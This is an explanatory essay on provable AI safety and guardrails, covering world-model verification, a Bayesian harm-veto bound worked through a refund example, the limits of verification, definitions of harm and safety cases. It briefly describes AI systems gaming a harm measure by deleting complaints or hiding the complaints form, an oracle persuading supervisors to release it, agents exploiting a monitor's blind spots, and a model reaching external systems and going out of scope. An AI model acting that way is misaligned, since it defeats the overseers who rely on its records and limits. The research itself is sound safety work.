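In his design, AI services draft a formal world model piece by piece, and people review it much as programmers review code. Other services help people express their wishes formally, partly by looking for outcomes people would hate even though they satisfy the stated wishes. A planner then learns to do well in the world model while a verified simulator looks for ways its plan could fail. Finally, a program proposes a compromise between the interests of everyone involved, and their representatives decide whether to deploy it.

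The plan depends on several hypotheses. People must be able to understand a world model that is accurate enough for the task. There must be a readable set of conditions that make human survival very likely when they all hold. An algorithm must be able to check plans against the model soon enough for developers to adopt the method. davidad expected that if any hypothesis failed, people would find out before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". This is plausible if nobody can build the model, but less so if the model predicts well everywhere except in a part that nobody thought to test.

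In a summary below the post, a reader gives a small test case. An AI must find a plan that puts two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and has no other large-scale effect. It must also prove that the plan does this with high probability in every model in the set. As with Tether's proofs in Lean, the AI that writes the proof doesn't have to be trustworthy. But the reader acknowledges that an AI capable of finding such a plan could also exploit any gap between the models and reality.

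In March 2024, davidad added a note that the draft was largely outdated. Its successor is Safeguarded AI, his programme thesis at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He no longer uses the old name as a title but still considers Safeguarded AI an open agency architecture.

### Estimating harm under many theories

Writing a world model by hand isn't feasible for most of what an agent might affect. Another approach is for a machine to learn many possible models and be guided by the more pessimistic ones.

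*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. Its developers would keep it that way by training it on a fixed objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world. They could also limit it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The paper suggests using it as a research tool for building more capable AI safely, or as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action causes harm and vetoes the action if that chance is too high.

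*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of such a veto. Suppose the shop's agent wants to refund 50 late orders in one batch, and harm means losing more than £1,000 to fraud. The predictor has four theories, ranging from A, in which nearly all the claims are genuine, to D, in which a criminal gang filed most of them. A theory's posterior is its probability after the predictor sees the data. It is proportional to the theory's prior, which is its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of the data under that theory.

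| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 4% | 20% |
| D | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 2%. A guardrail that used this average with a threshold of 5% would allow the refunds. But if C is the true theory, the risk is 20%.

The cautious method ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps a theory only if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm among the theories it has kept. If I_α is the set of these theories, τ\* the true one, Z the data so far and x the proposed action in its context, Bengio and colleagues prove that

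P(harm | x, τ\*, Z) ≤ max_{τ∈I_α} P(harm | x, τ, Z)

at every step and for every action, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α < δ × P(τ\*). Here P(τ\*) is the prior of the true theory.

If all four theories started at 25%, 95% confidence requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125. With α = 0.012, the guardrail keeps A, B and C and drops D, whose posterior is below the required 1.2%. The bound is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the refunds. 99% confidence requires α to be below 0.0025. D then stays in the set and the bound rises to 90%, so higher confidence makes the bound more pessimistic.

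The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior, which starts at 1/0.25 = 4. When the data come from the true theory, this number doesn't rise on average, whatever the agent does. The probability that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is therefore at most one in 20. So with at least 95% probability, the true theory's posterior never falls below 0.25/20 = 1.25%. Since α is smaller than that, the true theory then stays in the set, and the highest estimate in the set is at least as high as the true theory's own.

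A simpler version also works if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts, then uses the harm estimate from the theory with the largest product. Eventually this estimate is at least as high as the true risk, though the result doesn't specify how much data that takes. An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns breaks the assumption of an unchanging source, because its behaviour affects the data it sees.

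#### What the bound assumes

The main assumption is that one of the theories is true and had a prior above zero. The developer must also know roughly how large that prior was to choose α. This is reasonable for a dice game, but a true theory of a shop would have to give the exact probability of everything the predictor observes. Bengio and colleagues list working with partial theories as an open problem.

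The computation is also difficult, because the predictor needs accurate posteriors over a huge number of theories, and a neural network would have to estimate them. The bound doesn't account for the network's errors, and the agent that proposes actions might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simple game. An agent chooses among ten actions up to 25 times, and its rewards depend on a hidden pattern of ten zeros and ones. If any reward exceeds a limit, the game "explodes" and ends, so the agent's incentive to earn more conflicts with safety. The 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns have equal priors, so 95% confidence requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

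Over 10,000 games, the guardrail with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it allowed most actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average. The bound is correct, but in this game the values of α that made the guardrail useful were too large for a strong guarantee.

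Even a guardrail given the hidden pattern failed to prevent explosions in many games when its threshold was 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the risk over 25 actions is 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require a threshold of about 0.2% per action. Developers therefore have to set the threshold based on the task's length.

#### False records and persuasive answers

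The data about harm may also be false. Suppose the predictor learns about harm from the shop's complaints log. One theory predicts when customers suffer harm, and another predicts when the log records it. As long as the log is accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so more data cannot separate them. If the agent then deletes complaints, the data will favour the second theory, under which deleting complaints prevents harm. With a small enough α, both theories are very likely to stay in the set until the first deletion. The guardrail could then block that deletion, provided the first theory counts tampering as harmful.

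A predictor without tools can also influence people through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers whether a sufficiently capable question-answering system could persuade its supervisors to release it. In informal experiments, people playing the AI succeeded surprisingly often. One remedy the paper proposes is letting the system choose only from a short list of answers that are probably safe. A guardrail that can answer only "allow" or "block" fits this design, although a long series of such answers could still steer an agent.

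### No general test for arbitrary agents

Some critics doubt that proofs about agents are possible at all. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent always meets a given standard of behaviour. Jilk describes an agent by its policy, which maps its history of inputs and actions to its next action. A standard is a set of acceptable histories. It must forbid something and always leave the agent at least one acceptable action. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

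For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs one step of the program in each conversation and, if the program ever finishes, breaks the rules by sending a refund to a stranger. A procedure that could decide whether this agent ever breaks the rules could also decide whether the program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so no procedure can decide for every agent whether it will break the rules.

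But the theorem rules out only a test that gives the right answer for every possible agent. Jilk accepts that particular agents can be proved safe, such as one that never acts. He also describes a "deontological governor", essentially a monitor, that engineers could verify once and keep when the agent changes. Supporters of provable safety argue that engineers should design systems that can be proved safe and refuse to deploy any without a proof. This rule would reject some safe agents, but it wouldn't require a test that works for every agent.

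Proofs about the agent itself could still be very laborious. Jilk points out that each revision of the agent needs a new proof, and that for an agent that learns, the proof has to cover every possible history of inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to automate much of this work, and they expect the effort per system to fall once there are good specifications and verification methods to reuse.

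Replacing a neural network with ordinary code could make proofs easier. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes extracting a Python program from a network that had learned to add numbers. His group then used Dafny to prove that the program adds all numbers correctly, not only those in the network's training data. He calls it a toy example. It is much less clear whether anyone could do this for a refund agent's judgement.

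### World models leave things out

Jilk's argument about consequences is harder to answer than his theorem. A monitor controls actions, but people care about outcomes, and predicting them requires a model of physics and human behaviour. He concludes that researchers should stop using words like "guarantee" when describing the safety of general AI.

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a similar case from engineering. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that its software wouldn't fail because of internal bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so even with perfect software about 40% of missions would still fail. Self-driving cars also have formally verified parts, but no manufacturer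 can prove that its cars won't crash.

The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* considers the most serious AI threats even harder to model. He argues that to predict what a new virus does to a person, scientists would have to simulate the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate data on the body's starting state. He says that models of this kind would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

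Dickson's objection applies to the broader of two proposals by Dalrymple and colleagues, but not to the narrower one. The narrower proposal is for DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a way to recognise those pathogens but not a simulated body. The broader one is for an agent that verifies that any given sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a bound. The narrower goal seems achievable, but the broader one depends on biological knowledge that nobody has.

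Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection in several ways. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. It can also allow a range of human responses without predicting which will occur. They also point out that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. These replies are reasonable, but the more responses the model allows, the fewer actions the verifier can approve. If the model allowed for customers doing anything at all, the verifier would block nearly every refund.

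They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. But this would show only that a machine can have such a model. The verifier needs one that people can examine and trust, which might be harder to build. On the other hand, a model can be much simpler than the agent it constrains. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is hard to understand.

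Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that her machine matches the one described in the proof. Hardware attestation can identify the software on a chip, but it can't confirm that a DNA synthesiser's pumps and wiring match the design. He expects such proofs to need continuous physical inspections. The need for inspections weakens a benefit Dalrymple and colleagues hope for, which is that parties who don't trust each other, such as rival countries, could check the same certificate.

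### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model wouldn't specify which outcomes count as harm. Jilk considers the rule "never kill a human". A list of forbidden methods will always leave some out, and a general ban on causing death leaves open what "cause" means. Dickson's example is misinformation, since a genuine photograph presented out of context can mislead people.

Dalrymple and colleagues start by defining harm in terms of outcomes, each with a value between 0 and 1, and a default value that represents what people would normally expect in the situation. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when some alternative would have led to a better one. Suppose a customer with a broken kettle would normally expect an outcome worth 0.8, which a refund would give her. If the agent refuses the refund and leaves her at 0.3, the refusal harms her. If the default were 0.2,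 the same refusal would count as harmless. Under this definition, people who disagree about what counts as harm are mostly disagreeing about where to set the default.

An easily measured substitute for harm can also fail once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If the shop measures harm by the number of complaints, the agent can lower that number by making the complaints form hard to find.

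davidad wants conditions strict enough to rule out some of the worst outcomes, without trying to formalise everything people value. He compares these conditions to laws, which draw clear lines around a few definitely bad things. Bengio and colleagues would instead keep several interpretations of harm as separate theories and use the most pessimistic plausible one. This protects against choosing the wrong interpretation, as long as the right one is included, but a single overcautious interpretation could block a great deal of harmless work.

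### Safety cases

A developer who can't prove a bound on harm can still present a safety case for others to examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and researchers are now debating how to apply them to the most capable AI systems.

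The main claim in the shop's safety case might be that the agent is acceptably safe to handle refunds of up to £100. This claim could depend on four others.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Refunds never exceed the amount paid | A proof about the harness |
| No payment bypasses the monitor | The monitor's log matches the payment provider's records |
| Fewer than 0.1% of refunds go to the wrong person | 3,000 clean test refunds, sampled from ordinary requests |
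| Staff can halt the agent within 100 seconds | Timed drills |

A safety case is weaker than a proof because people have to judge whether the evidence is good enough and the supporting claims are sufficient. If each of the four claims is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are could be as low as 80%. The argument may also leave out a danger that nobody considered, such as an agent that sends customers insulting emails. However, a safety case can combine a proof, a statistical bound and a drill, and an outsider can see which claim to challenge. Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to present safety cases, but with quantified guarantees.

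A developer may need such an argument before training a model as well as before releasing it. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards by tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions. An unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

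A safety case for a training run can't rely on tests of the finished model, because that model doesn't exist yet. Tests of its predecessor are weak evidence, since a newer model can be worse, as OpenAI found when GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying in scope. Tests during the run go out of date because each training step changes the model, and the 3/n rule assumes that all n tests are run on the same model. The safety case would therefore have to rest mostly on containment, including which networks and credentials the model can reach and who can stop the run. It should also state in advance which observations would make the developer stop the run.
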